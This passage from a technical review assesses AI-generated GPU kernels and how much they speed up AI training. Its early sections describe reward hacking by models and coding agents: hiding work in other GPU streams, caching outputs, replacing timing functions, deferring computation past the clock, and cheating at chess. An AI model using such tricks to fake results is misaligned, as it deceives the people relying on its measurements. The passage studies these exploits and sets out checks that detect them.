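The fault involved streams, which are queues of GPU work that can run at the same time. KernelBench measured the time between a start marker and an end marker in the main stream, but the programs moved their work to other streams. If a program put 10 milliseconds of work in a second stream and 0.1 milliseconds in the main one, the test could record only 0.1 milliseconds. The output was still correct because the evaluator waited for the whole GPU to finish before comparing results.

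Li and colleagues took several steps to reduce random timing errors. They reserved a GPU for each test, ran the old and new programs in random order, and measured each candidate for 30 minutes. If a speedup was above 3×, they repeated the test on a second GPU. None of these steps could reveal the fault, because the new program skipped the same work on both GPUs.

If the 168 unaffected programs averaged 3.12×, as the corrected set does, the other 82 must have averaged about 48× for the overall average to reach 17.7×. The researchers fixed the fault by making the end marker wait for every stream. The table compares the first result with the corrected ones.

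| Baseline | Average | Median | Maximum | Tasks with a speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PyTorch, first version | 17.7× | | 449× | |
| Plain PyTorch, corrected | 3.12× | 1.42× | 120× | 226 of 250 |
| PyTorch's compiler | 2.77× | 1.72× | 69× | 203 of 250 |
| PyTorch with CUDA Graphs | 2.81× | 1.20× | 98× | 147 of 229 |

CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature available to any PyTorch user, records a series of kernel launches and replays them together, which saves time when the kernels are short. CUDA-L1's program for one LSTM, an older type of network for processing sequences, ran 3.4 times as fast as the original with CUDA Graphs, but its other changes gave no benefit without it. The 1.20× median in the last row is therefore a better estimate of what the new code adds.

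Even the corrected averages depend on a few unusual tasks. The 120× speedup comes from a convolution task in which one setting is zero, so the program skips the entire computation. On the diagonal-matrix task, another program runs 64 times as fast by scaling each row in one line of ordinary PyTorch, without a new kernel. Leaving out these two tasks would reduce the average speedup over plain PyTorch from 3.12× to about 2.4×.

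Outside users contributed to the corrections. On the Hugging Face page for *CUDA-L1*, one user reported speedups below 1.5× on five randomly chosen tasks after fixing the timing and removing CUDA Graphs and special PyTorch settings. The authors replied that they had fixed the timing and added stronger baselines. Five tasks are too few to estimate an average, but the result is consistent with the corrected median.

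### A false 1,000× speedup in 2026

Similar faults appear in newer work. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) used coding agents to write kernels for parts of language models, including a fused kernel for a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each word fragment to a few of many small networks. In early runs, the kernel's reported speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000×.

The benchmark had supplied the same input tensors, at the same memory addresses, in every round. The agent added a cache that recognized them and returned the stored output. The code did the calculation only in the first round, then passed the correctness check in every later round in almost no time. In real use, each batch of text is new, so the cache would save nothing. Unlike Sakana and DeepReinforce, the researchers recognized the problem themselves and reported the figure as an example of a false speedup.

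They responded by adding rules against such tricks to every agent's instructions. Instructions alone are weak protection. CUDA-L1's prompt also prohibited caching, but Li and colleagues list caching among the tricks their model used. They also concluded that better prompts would not have fixed the timing fault.

### Evaluator faults and how to check for them

The table groups the known faults by what went wrong.

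| Fault | Examples | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness not properly tested | The output memory already holds the answer; the kernel uses 16-bit arithmetic in a 32-bit task | Run the new kernel first; fill the output memory with meaningless values; set a tolerance that suits the number format |
| Time not fully counted | Work runs in another stream; timed runs return stored results; the program replaces the timing function | Wait for every stream; use new inputs in each timed run and check the outputs; keep the clock out of the program's reach |
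| Work left to an existing library | The program calls PyTorch or cuBLAS, or contains a new kernel that it never uses | Record which kernels actually run |
| Inputs too narrow | The correct output is constant; the kernel works well for only one size | Vary the sizes and values; remove tasks whose output barely depends on the input |

Some tricks get past simple versions of these checks. Li and colleagues describe a program that returned an object containing the two input matrices instead of their product. It performed the multiplication only when the evaluator read the object to check the answer, after the clock had stopped. The researchers now require the output to be an ordinary tensor with its own memory before the timing ends. They also test each program on 1,000 random inputs, because they found KernelBench's usual five too few. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab has added an option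 that draws inputs from several distributions, including some that occasionally produce very large values.

Calling a tuned library routine may be the best way to compute a matrix product, and the program is still faster if it saves time elsewhere. It becomes a problem when someone presents the result as a new kernel. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) therefore filtered Sakana's archive before using it for comparison. For each of 59 tasks, the researchers chose the fastest kernel listed as correct that neither exploited the test nor only called PyTorch.

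Sakana and DeepReinforce also used language models to inspect code. Lange and colleagues' models predicted whether a kernel would compile, access memory correctly and give accurate results, and were right 73% to 82% of the time. Whenever a speedup rose sharply, DeepReinforce had DeepSeek-R1 check for reward hacking by comparing the code with examples of known tricks, and it reports that this was over 60% accurate. It also capped the reward for any one result during training, so a false 100× speedup was rewarded little more than a large genuine one. These measures reduce reward hacking but miss too many cases to replace a sound test.

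Comparing a reported time with the chip's physical limits can expose a false speedup even if nobody knows how the program produced it. For example, Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates that an H100 needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in bf16, so any shorter reported time must be wrong.

The same check casts doubt on Sakana's claimed 381× speedup for instance normalization. If the task had 67 million 32-bit numbers, like KernelBench's original layer-normalization task, reading and writing each number once would move 537 million bytes. The H100's main memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so even a perfect kernel would need 0.16 milliseconds. For a 381× speedup, the PyTorch version would have to take at least 61 milliseconds, long enough to read all the data about 760 times. A straightforward program reads it only two or three times.

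The limit has to be based on the work the task requires, which may be less than the work the baseline does. In the diagonal-matrix task, a full product of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes at least 2.05 milliseconds in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on an H100. Scaling the rows gives the same answer and takes at least 0.04 milliseconds, so a speedup of about 50× is physically possible. Lange and colleagues' later system reached 51× on this task.

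Checking speedups against a physical limit does not catch small false gains. If a good kernel could be three times as fast as PyTorch, a false speedup of 1.5× would pass the check. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends reading the code of any high-scoring program, because new tricks keep appearing after developers fix the known ones.

### How common reward hacking is

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's benchmark rejected 589 submissions by AI agents, or 14.5% of the total, using tests during each run and a language model's inspection of the code.

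| Trick | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work hidden in another stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored results | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

These are only the cases that the checks caught, so the true share may be higher.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) measured reward hacking in three frontier models, run in five agent configurations on KernelBench and on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems. The agents saw their scores on one set of tests while they revised their programs, and the researchers evaluated the programs on a second, hidden set. They counted an optimization as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one.

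By this measure, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones were reward hacking. The share rose with more revision, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Systems such as METR's KernelAgent do find their best genuine kernels after hundreds of attempts, but a search that long needs stronger tests than a short one.

The 73.8% figure is not directly comparable with the 14.5% from SOL-ExecBench because it is based on a much broader definition of reward hacking. The definition includes kernels that do all the required work but are faster only for the visible input sizes, not the hidden ones. The figure therefore does not mean that three-quarters of the programs skipped calculations or tampered with the clock.

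*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* also tested having the agents review their own work, either at random or after a sudden jump in the visible score. In some cases, this reduced the rate of reward hacking on KernelBench by about 17 to 19 percentage points. On ALE-Bench it brought no consistent improvement, and in some settings it made reward hacking more common.

It is still unclear whether stronger models use such tricks more or less. Weaker models may rarely write a kernel that is both correct and fast, so training could push them towards tricks as the easiest way to earn a reward. In *Kevin* (2025), for example, the base model QwQ-32B had a mean speedup of only 0.53× over plain PyTorch before it was trained to write kernels.

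But stronger models may be better at finding tricks. Clark describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which models played chess against a strong program. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 sometimes cheated, for example by replacing the opponent's program, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when prompted. Chess is a very different task from writing kernels, so this is only indirect evidence.

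The software around a model, known as the harness, also affects how often it reward-hacks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly rewrote the harness. On 38 test cases involving kernels, later agents reward-hacked less often than earlier ones, even though the score used to select them did not measure reward hacking. The researchers could not tell which rewrites caused the improvement.

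## Language-model kernels against expert code and in production

A kernel that is much faster than plain PyTorch can still be slower than one an expert would write. Some researchers have therefore compared AI-written kernels with stronger baselines: code that engineers have tuned for months, the best entries in a programming contest, and software already running in a company's products.

### Attention on NVIDIA's B200

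Attention is one of the hardest kernels to improve, because nearly every language model depends on it and many experts have worked on it. The two leading versions on NVIDIA's B200 GPU are FlashAttention-4 and the kernel in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks. Engineers spent months on each. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 try to beat both.

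In AlphaEvolve, a fixed procedure chooses which earlier programs the language model sees and when to test each new one. AVO leaves these decisions to the agent, which can also read documentation and measure where a kernel loses time. The agent's reference material included the source code of FlashAttention-4, so it could build on the experts' design. The agent worked for seven days without human help, explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions.

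In causal attention, where each word can draw only on earlier ones, the final kernel was 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. When words could also draw on later ones, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long texts, with no measurable gain on short ones. The new kernel reached up to 1,668 trillion operations per second. The chip's peak in this format is about 2,250 trillion, so a kernel running at that peak would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

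The researchers timed the kernel on the same text lengths that had guided the search, which favours it slightly. However, the agent took only 30 minutes to adapt it to grouped-query attention, a common variant that saves memory, where it beat cuDNN by up to 7.0%. All these tests cover only the forward pass on a prompt.

The largest single improvement came from removing a branch. To avoid very large numbers in softmax, the kernel subtracts the highest score so far from each score. If the highest score in the first tile is 2 and a later tile contains a 5, the kernel has to multiply its running totals by e^(2 − 5), or about 0.05. Version 19 checked whether the highest score had changed and skipped this step if it had not. Version 20 always multiplies, using a factor of 1 when nothing has changed, so like the branch-free sorting routines it does extra work to avoid a branch. The extra multiplication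 takes little time, and the threads no longer have to wait for each other at the check. This made non-causal attention 8.1% faster and causal attention 1.6% faster.

The agent also changed how the kernel divides a fixed supply of registers among 16 groups of threads. FlashAttention-4 gives 192 registers to each of the eight groups that compute softmax, 80 to each of the four that rescale the totals, and 48 to each of the other four. The agent found that the rescaling groups were running out of registers and had to use slower memory. It took eight registers from each softmax group and gave eight more to each of the other groups, which made non-causal attention another 2.1% faster.

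### Newer operations and low-precision products

Chen and colleagues used the same agent on operations that experts have tuned less. The table compares the results.

| Operation | Expert baseline | Search time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attention | cuDNN | 7 days | 1.00× to 1.04× |
| Causal attention | FlashAttention-4 | 7 days | 1.05× to 1.11× |
| Triangle attention, used to predict protein structures | NVIDIA's cuEquivariance | 7 days | 1.05× to 1.06× |
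| Grouped matrix products in MXFP4, a four-bit format | OpenAI's Triton kernel | 24 hours | 1.10× |
| Sparse attention, which skips part of the text | MiniMax's kernel | 24 hours | 1.49× |
| Mixture-of-experts layer in fp8 | FlashInfer-Bench reference | 24 hours | 1.60× |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer alternative to attention | Flash Linear Attention | 7 days | up to 4.1× |

The gains are smallest against NVIDIA's own libraries and largest for Gated DeltaNet, whose baseline is an open-source library written in Triton. The 4.1× gain is also the best case, for short texts in large batches. Expert kernels can also perform poorly outside the uses they were designed for. *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that FlashAttention-4 is generally slower than cuDNN on long sequences and on column attention, which models for tabular data use.

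The low-precision results show how much the baseline matters. On the low-precision tasks of NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench, the kernels by Qu and colleagues averaged a 9.19× speedup over optimized PyTorch code. Against kernels that experts wrote for the purpose, AVO achieved speedups of 1.10× on a four-bit product and 1.60× on an eight-bit layer. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

Qu and colleagues also found that faster kernels can be less reliable. One of their kernels ran at 1.62× and gave correct results for every input shape, but its 16-bit numbers overflowed when the inputs were unusually large. They replaced it with a safer kernel that ran at 0.48×. Their kernels are difficult to check by hand because the median length is about 7,000 lines.

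### Training a model on one contest problem

GPU MODE, an online community of kernel developers, runs contests in which anyone can submit a kernel. One contest used TriMul, an operation from the protein-structure model AlphaFold. TriMul combines a large matrix product with several small steps, such as normalization and multiplication by gates. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used this contest to test TTT-Discover, a system that trains a language model while it works on a single problem.

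AlphaEvolve and AVO search with a model whose weights stay fixed. They can add lessons from earlier attempts to the next prompt, but without those lessons the model is no better at the problem after 10,000 attempts than at the start. TTT-Discover updates the model's weights after every batch of attempts. The resulting model may be useless for anything else, but this does not matter because the researchers keep only the best kernel.

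Each of the 50 training steps has four parts:

1. A selection rule picks eight starting points from the kernels found so far. It favours those that have led to the fastest kernels but sometimes tries neglected ones.
2. The model writes 64 new kernels from each starting point, or 512 in all.
3. The evaluator times them on an H100 GPU. The reward is higher for a shorter running time, and zero for a kernel that fails the correctness test.
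4. Training adjusts the model to make kernels like the best ones more likely.

The last part differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model to raise its average reward. Suppose one of four attempts fails and scores 0, two score 1.0, and the best scores 1.1. Ordinary training would credit each attempt with its score minus the average of 0.775, so the two middling attempts would get 0.225 each and the best would get 0.325. It would reinforce all three by similar amounts, and the model could end up producing safe, middling kernels.

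TTT-Discover instead weights each attempt by e^(βR), where R is the reward and β determines how strongly the best attempts dominate. An attempt's credit is its weight divided by the average weight, minus 1. With a β of 20, the best attempt in the example gets a credit of 2.15, the middling ones get −0.57 each, and the failure gets −1, so training encourages only the best attempt. In practice, the system adjusts β for each starting point, because a high value makes early training unstable.

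The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and a run cost about $500. The table gives the running times in microseconds. The fourth column shows the best of 25,600 separate attempts by the same model without training.

| GPU | Best human entry | TTT-Discover | Without training | Speedup over best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 4,532 | 2,198 | 9,220 | 2.06× |
| NVIDIA H100 | 1,371 | 1,161 | 5,390 | 1.18× |
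| NVIDIA B200 | 1,039 | 914 | 3,255 | 1.14× |
| AMD MI300X | 2,516 | 1,556 | 4,902 | 1.62× |

The training runs timed kernels only on the H100, yet the best kernel also beat the human entries on the other three chips. It is less clear how strong those entries were. On the H100, the second-best human entry took 2,368 microseconds, so only one human entry was very fast. A contest with one such entry is a weaker test than a comparison with a library that a company's engineers have tuned for months.

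The comparison with untrained attempts doesn't isolate the effect of training either, because those attempts all started from scratch, while TTT-Discover could also build on its earlier kernels.

In a second contest, for the attention method used in DeepSeek's models, TTT-Discover's kernels were 0.2% to 1% slower than the best human entry. They relied mainly on a setting of PyTorch's compiler rather than new low-level code. The researchers had to train the system on NVIDIA's H200 although the contest used AMD's MI300X, and this mismatch may have hurt its results.

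### Fixed models on the same problem

Searches with fixed models soon reached similar results on TriMul. *K-Search* (2026) reports a running time of 1,030 microseconds on an H100, compared with TTT-Discover's 1,161. Because the contest had closed, the researchers measured the kernel on their own machines with the official test program.

*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) later timed both kernels under three versions of Triton, the language they are written in. The times are in microseconds.

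| Kernel | Published | Triton 3.3.1 | Triton 3.4.0 | Triton 3.6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Search | 1,030 | 1,131 | 1,169 | 1,154 |
| TTT-Discover | 1,161 | 1,262 | 1,229 | 1,164 |

K-Search's kernel was faster under every compiler version, but its lead shrank from about 12% to 1%. A newer compiler can remove most of the difference between two good kernels, so a lead of a few percent is weak evidence that one is better unless both ran with the same software.

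Other contest entries also overtook TTT-Discover. *EurekAgent* (2026) downloaded the leading entries for the A100 and timed them on one machine, in random order, alongside its own kernels. TTT-Discover's kernel came sixth. EurekAgent's best kernel was about 10.8% better than TTT-Discover's and 4.3% better than the strongest leaderboard entry, so that entry must have been about 6% or 7% better than TTT-Discover's.

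Training on the problem is therefore one way to get a fast kernel from a modest open model for a few hundred dollars, but it isn't necessary. These results cannot show which approach is better in general, because the systems used different language models, prompts and amounts of computing.

### Meta's KernelEvolve

At Meta, the main problem is the number of kernels. The company uses more than a thousand models to choose advertisements, and they run on NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and Meta's own MTIA chips. *KernelEvolve* (2025) estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimize a kernel for one kind of chip. The system of the same name automates this work and is in regular use.

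KernelEvolve arranges its attempts in a tree. At each step, it selects an earlier kernel, and a language model such as Claude 4.5 or GPT-5 writes a new version. The prompt contains test results and relevant passages from a library of technical documents. These documents are essential for Meta's private MTIA chips, because public models were not trained on code for them. A kernel's score is its speedup over the output of PyTorch's compiler, or zero if its results differ too much from PyTorch's.

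One example is a convolution that slides along a user's history of actions. PyTorch's direct method is a weak baseline because engineers know a faster one, which treats the sequence as a flat image and uses cuDNN's highly tuned image routine. The table gives KernelEvolve's speedup over both methods on an H100 with 16-bit numbers. Each shape lists the batch size, input channels, output channels and sequence length.

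| Shape | Over the direct method | Over the image method |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 × 96 × 96 × 200 (used in production) | 2.30× | 1.62× |
| 64 × 96 × 96 × 200 | 1.91× | 1.26× |
| 32 × 64 × 64 × 512 | 2.19× | 1.41× |
| 32 × 256 × 256 × 1,024 | 1.32× | 0.91× |
| 64 × 768 × 768 × 1,024 | 0.63× | 0.49× |

The better baseline reduces the gain on the production shape from 2.30× to 1.62×. The remaining gain comes mainly from fusion. The image method uses four kernels, two of which only rearrange the data before and after the convolution, while KernelEvolve's version uses two. On the largest shape, arithmetic takes more of the time, and the new kernel is half as fast as cuDNN. Meta therefore chooses a kernel for each shape and uses the standard library wherever the library is faster.

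The gain also depends on the chip. The speedup over the image method on the production shape was 1.35× on NVIDIA's A100, 1.25× on AMD's MI300, 1.06× on the newer MI350 and 4.71× on MTIA. The large gain on MTIA fits the explanation in *KernelEvolve* that software libraries for a company's own chip are less mature. It does not explain why the gains on AMD's chips were smaller than the gain on the A100, even though NVIDIA has been developing its cuDNN library for a long time.

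Some kernels are valuable because no version existed before. Meta's models prepare their input with more than 200 operations, such as sorting values into ranges or shortening lists. If MTIA lacks a kernel for just one of them, the whole preparation step may have to move to separate servers with ordinary processors. In one comparison, the move raised the response time for the slowest 1% of requests from 61 to 97 milliseconds. A new kernel can make the move unnecessary even if it is far from optimal.

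In a later post, *KernelEvolve* (2026), Meta reports two results for complete models. The Andromeda advertising model handled over 60% more requests in the same time on NVIDIA GPUs, although it already used PyTorch's compiler and NVIDIA's libraries. Training throughput for another advertising model rose by over 25% on MTIA. Meta also reports that work that used to take experts weeks now takes hours.

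These figures are more informative than speedups of single kernels because they cover whole models. A 60% rise in throughput means 37.5% less time per request. If the new kernels were twice as fast as the old ones, Amdahl's law implies that the old ones took up three-quarters of the running time, so KernelEvolve must have improved a large part of the model. But Meta picked these two examples from a very large number of models, so they don't show the average gain. Meta also doesn't list the kernels it replaced.

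*MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Google for its TPUs. Voss (2026) reports in *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* that the system's kernels averaged a 2.32× speedup over human-written versions of eight production kernels, and 1.58× on a set of 50 test tasks. The headline is misleading because 2.32× is the average speedup of individual kernels, not of a TPU's whole workload. It is also much larger than the few percent gained on attention, which suggests that people had tuned the eight kernels much less thoroughly than the attention kernels.

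### Encryption kernels on TPUs

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, but the calculations take hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times as much work and memory. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried to speed up three such calculations. Their baselines were two specialist libraries, Jaxite and CROSS, written by experts including some of the same researchers. Each search used 100 TPU v5e chips and took at most 24 hours.

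A wrong result could make the encryption useless, so the tests were strict. For the first scheme, TFHE, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the new code, decrypted the results and compared them with the correct answers. An early version of this test did not cover every entry in a lookup table, so the researchers had to extend it to prevent reward hacking. People also reviewed the best program before adding it to the library.

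The largest gain was in bootstrapping, a step in TFHE that refreshes encrypted data so that the calculation can continue. Three changes account for it:

- The new code handles eight rounds of a loop at a time, so it can load shared values once instead of eight times. This reduced the time from 10 to 7.8 milliseconds.
- It splits one large block of data in two, so that the chip can load one part while it works on the other. This brought the time down to 6.3 milliseconds.
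- It drops an unnecessary conversion between number formats, which brought the time down to between 3.5 and 4 milliseconds.

The third change required some understanding of the encryption method. The values involved are always between 0 and 255, and the bf16 format represents every whole number in that range exactly. According to the title of the change in Jaxite, the new code uses one bf16 number where the old code used four. Nobody had made this change before, though an expert who noticed the range could have.

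Overall, bootstrapping became 2.5 times as fast. In the second scheme, CKKS, rotating the encrypted values became 1.31 times as fast and multiplying them 1.18 times. Gorantala and colleagues credit the gain in rotation mainly to a better data layout in one stage, whose share of the time fell from 12% to 4%. By their timings, that stage went from about 585 to 150 microseconds, which saved about 435 of the 1,120 microseconds saved in the whole rotation, so more than half of the saving must have come from other parts of the code.

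AlphaEvolve sped up bootstrapping only after the researchers let it change several operations together and scored it on the total bootstrapping time. Earlier searches that optimized a single operation, such as polynomial multiplication, did not make the complete calculation faster.

### Speedups that start from slow code

AI companies also test whether new models can speed up kernels or training code, and publish the results in system cards, the reports released with the models. Speedups of tens or hundreds of times in these tests are measured against deliberately slow code, so they are weak evidence that a model can improve on expert work.

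Suppose a test starts with a simple matrix kernel that runs at 2% of the chip's peak speed, while the standard library reaches 90%. A model whose kernel only matches the library scores 45×. One whose kernel is 5% faster than the library, which would be a real advance, scores about 47×. Such a test can still track progress from one model to the next, because each improvement between the simple kernel and the library raises the score.

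Even a benchmark with a generally sound baseline can include a few tasks where the baseline is slow. On one task in SOL-ExecBench, Qu and colleagues' kernel was 1,062 times as fast as the baseline, most likely because the PyTorch code for that task was extremely inefficient. Because they report a geometric mean, leaving this task out would lower the average for the 94 single operations only from 4.04× to about 3.8×.

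### Tuning and new ideas

Most of the gains in these cases came from known techniques. TTT-Discover's kernels fuse small steps, store intermediate results in 16 bits and leave the large matrix product to NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. The contest organizers called this approach "similar to the current best human solutions, but executed on better". They also warned that 16-bit storage, which the contest allowed, might cause numerical problems in a full model. In the encryption work, Gorantala and colleagues wrote prompts to steer AlphaEvolve towards better implementations and away from new algorithms.

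*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, May 2026) examined how much such systems rely on tuning. The researchers recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four open systems similar to AlphaEvolve on 6 mathematical problems and 10 programming-contest problems. A language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 200 edits.

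The most common type of edit changed numerical settings. Edits that reorganized the program were rarer but had 1.55 times the odds of improving the score compared with other edits. Edits that made the code more efficient had 1.61 times the odds. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier, usually about five rounds before.

Pelleriti and colleagues then tested whether ordinary tuning could replace the later part of a search. They took programs from the middle of runs on the mathematical problems and used a standard optimization method to adjust the numbers in them, leaving their structure unchanged and allowing only 24 trials per program. For 13 of 15 programs, the tuned version matched or beat the best result of the entire run. On one geometry problem, the full search reached a score of 0.521, while a tuned program from the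 middle of the same run reached 0.886.

The systems contributed more than tuning, because their search had produced the structure of those programs. The result suggests that the language model is most useful early in the search, and that a cheaper method could do much of the later work. The study did not include GPU kernels, where changing a number such as the tile size can require changes elsewhere in the code.

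The records of kernel searches partly fit this pattern. In Qu and colleagues' runs, 73% to 85% of the improvement in the average score came in the first 15% of the time. AVO made its largest gains in five of its 40 versions, with long stretches of little progress in between. But some of the later progress depended on more than tuning. On one low-precision task, Qu and colleagues' best kernel descended from a line of 270 versions that rose from 6.25× to 27.36×. Of the steps in that line, 76 brought no gain or made the kernel slower, so a method that only adjusted the numbers in the fastest kernel so far would have missed that route.

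## How much faster AI training becomes: the cases compared

Only a few of the AI-written routines have a measured gain for a whole training run, model or company. The table compares the main cases and uses the corrected results for the AI CUDA Engineer and CUDA-L1. An empty cell means the developers have published no figure or have not reported using the result.

| System and task | Baseline | Gain on the routine | End-to-end gain | In use |
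|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor: matrices with 8,192 rows on a TPU v2 | Standard routine | 1.10× | | |
| AlphaDev: sorting five items | Old libc++ code | 3.43× | 1.01× for 262,144 items | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve: 48-multiplication scheme | Two rounds of Strassen | At most 1.02× | | |
| AlphaEvolve: tile sizes for a Gemini kernel | Experts' rule | 1.23× | 1% less training time | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve: attention in a trained model | Compiler's output | 1.32× | | |
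| AlphaEvolve: scheduling in data centres | Rule in use | | 0.7% of computing resources | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve: training a Klarna model | Klarna's own code | | 2×, probably with changes to the model | |
| AI CUDA Engineer: single KernelBench operations | Plain PyTorch | 1.10× (median) | | |
| CUDA-L1: all KernelBench tasks | Plain PyTorch | 1.42× (median) | | |
| CompoundingKernel: low-precision operations on a B200 | Optimized PyTorch | 9.19× | | |
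| TTT-Discover: TriMul on an H100 | Best human contest entry | 1.18× | | |
| AVO: causal attention on a B200 | NVIDIA's cuDNN | 1.00× to 1.04× | | |
| KernelEvolve: advertising models | cuDNN, for one convolution | 1.62× | Over 25% more training throughput for one model | Yes |

### Strong and weak baselines

The gains depend mostly on how much work people had already put into the baseline. Specialists had tuned the attention kernel in cuDNN for months, and the gain there was only a few percent. The two largest speedups came from a sorting routine that had not changed in over a decade, and from operations that mostly had no library kernel suited to the new chip.

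One kernel for the small language model Llama-3.2-1B shows how much the choice of baseline matters. An AI agent wrote it as a megakernel, a single kernel that carries out all the operations needed to produce the next token. *ForgeSystem* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with five other programs on an H100 GPU.

| Baseline | Speedup of the AI-written kernel |
|---|---|
| Megakernel written by hand | 0.99× |
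| SGLang, a program for running language models | 1.37× |
| vLLM, another such program | 1.50× |
| MPK, a compiler that produces megakernels | 1.52× |
| llama.cpp, a program written in C++ | 1.84× |

The same kernel is therefore either slightly slower than existing code or 1.84 times as fast. He and colleagues report average speedups on individual operations of 1.016× over expert libraries in 22 tests and 1.394× over kernels from other AI systems in seven tests. Gains also shrink when the measurement covers more of the system. Across 13 combinations of model and text length or batch size, the megakernels averaged a 1.21× speedup over SGLang on a single decoding step, but 1.11× inside the complete server.

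Two recent systems optimize whole training programs, so their speedups are already end-to-end. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes an agent that builds a training program from an empty folder for one model and one type of chip. On H100 GPUs, its programs were 1.05 to 1.09 times as fast as NVIDIA's Megatron-LM for ordinary models and 1.18 times as fast for a mixture-of-experts model. On Huawei's Ascend chips, they were 1.16 times as fast as Huawei's own framework and 1.33 times as fast as PyTorch. Model quality was about the same in the three settings where the researchers tested it. The largest model tested had 16 billion weights.

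*InfraRSI* (2026) reports a larger average speedup, 1.83×, for an agent that changes the settings and code of existing training programs. But its baselines were much weaker, using an average of 17.4% of the chips' peak arithmetic, compared with 30.0% after tuning. The largest speedup, 2.75×, was for a program that started at 6.4%. Part of that gain came from turning on PyTorch's compiler, which any user can do.

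### How far training runs are from the chips' peak

Engineers use model FLOPs utilization (MFU) to measure how much faster a training run could become. MFU is the arithmetic the model needs divided by the arithmetic its chips could do at peak speed in the time the run takes. If a run reaches 25%, perfect kernels could make it at most 1/0.25 = 4 times as fast, as long as the number format and the amount of arithmetic stay the same.

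According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection trained Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion weights, on 6,144 GPUs and reached 21% in steady operation. *EngGPT2* (2026) also reports an average of about 21%, with peaks of 31%. Other developers report useful operations per second. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives 368 trillion per H100 for DeepSeek-V3. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives 858 trillion per B300 for a model with 1.2 trillion weights.

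The last two setups use 8-bit numbers for much of the work and 16-bit or longer numbers for the rest. The chips' peak speed with 8-bit numbers is twice their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, so the table gives a range for each setup, and the true limit lies within that range.

| Training setup | GPUs | Share of peak | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, steady operation | 6,144 | 21% | 4.8× |
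| Beam, including slow periods after restarts | 6,144 | 18% | 5.6× |
| EngGPT2, average | up to 512 | 21% | 4.8× |
| DeepSeek-V3 with Megatron Core | 1,024 | 19% to 37% | 2.7× to 5.4× |
| Olmo-core, 1.2 trillion weights | up to 512 | 19% to 38% | 2.6× to 5.2× |
| InfraRSI, ordinary model with 27 billion weights | 8 | 45% | 2.2× |

Mixture-of-experts models tend to have low utilization because they do little arithmetic for their size. The chips still have to store all the small networks (the experts), exchange updates for them and adjust every weight. Tao and colleagues found that adding experts slowed their earlier software even though the useful work per word fragment hardly changed.

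In practice, the limit is lower than the table shows. Some chips cannot reach their advertised peak even on one large matrix product. *LLMQ* (2025) measured about three-quarters of that peak on NVIDIA's L40S, but slightly more than the peak on two consumer GPUs. AVO's attention kernel reached 74% of the B200's peak. If Beam's kernels could reach only 75% of peak rather than 100%, the largest possible speedup would fall from 4.8× to 3.6×.

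Many runs also save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again when the backward pass needs them. The forward pass makes up about a third of the arithmetic in training, so a run that repeats all of it does four units of work for every three that count towards MFU. Even with perfect kernels, such a run could not exceed 75% MFU. In a test by Tao and colleagues, recomputation reduced throughput by about a fifth.

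Faster kernels also don't shorten the time when a run is not making progress. Beam's pretraining restarted 103 times in 21.9 days, and each restart typically lost about an hour. Only 77% of the total time contributed to the final model. If perfect kernels had made that part 5.6 times as fast and the interruptions had taken as long as before, the whole run would have been 2.7 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. A shorter run would have fewer interruptions, so the real limit is somewhat higher.

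Reflection gained more from fixing the interruptions than it would have from most of the kernel improvements in this field. Better fault detection, changes to how often the program saved its progress, and other fixes raised the productive share from 73.2% to 92.3% for the last part of the run, equivalent to a speedup of 1.26×. Doubling the speed of a run would take about 70 separate gains of 1%, like the one for Gemini.

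### Gains that the ceiling leaves out

The limit applies only to a fixed calculation on fixed hardware, and developers can change both. They can choose a model that needs fewer operations. Beam, for example, uses 23 billion of its 501 billion weights for each word fragment, so it does about a twentieth of the arithmetic of a same-sized model that uses all its weights. Fast matrix multiplication also reduces the number of operations, but its rounding errors are too large for most low-precision training.

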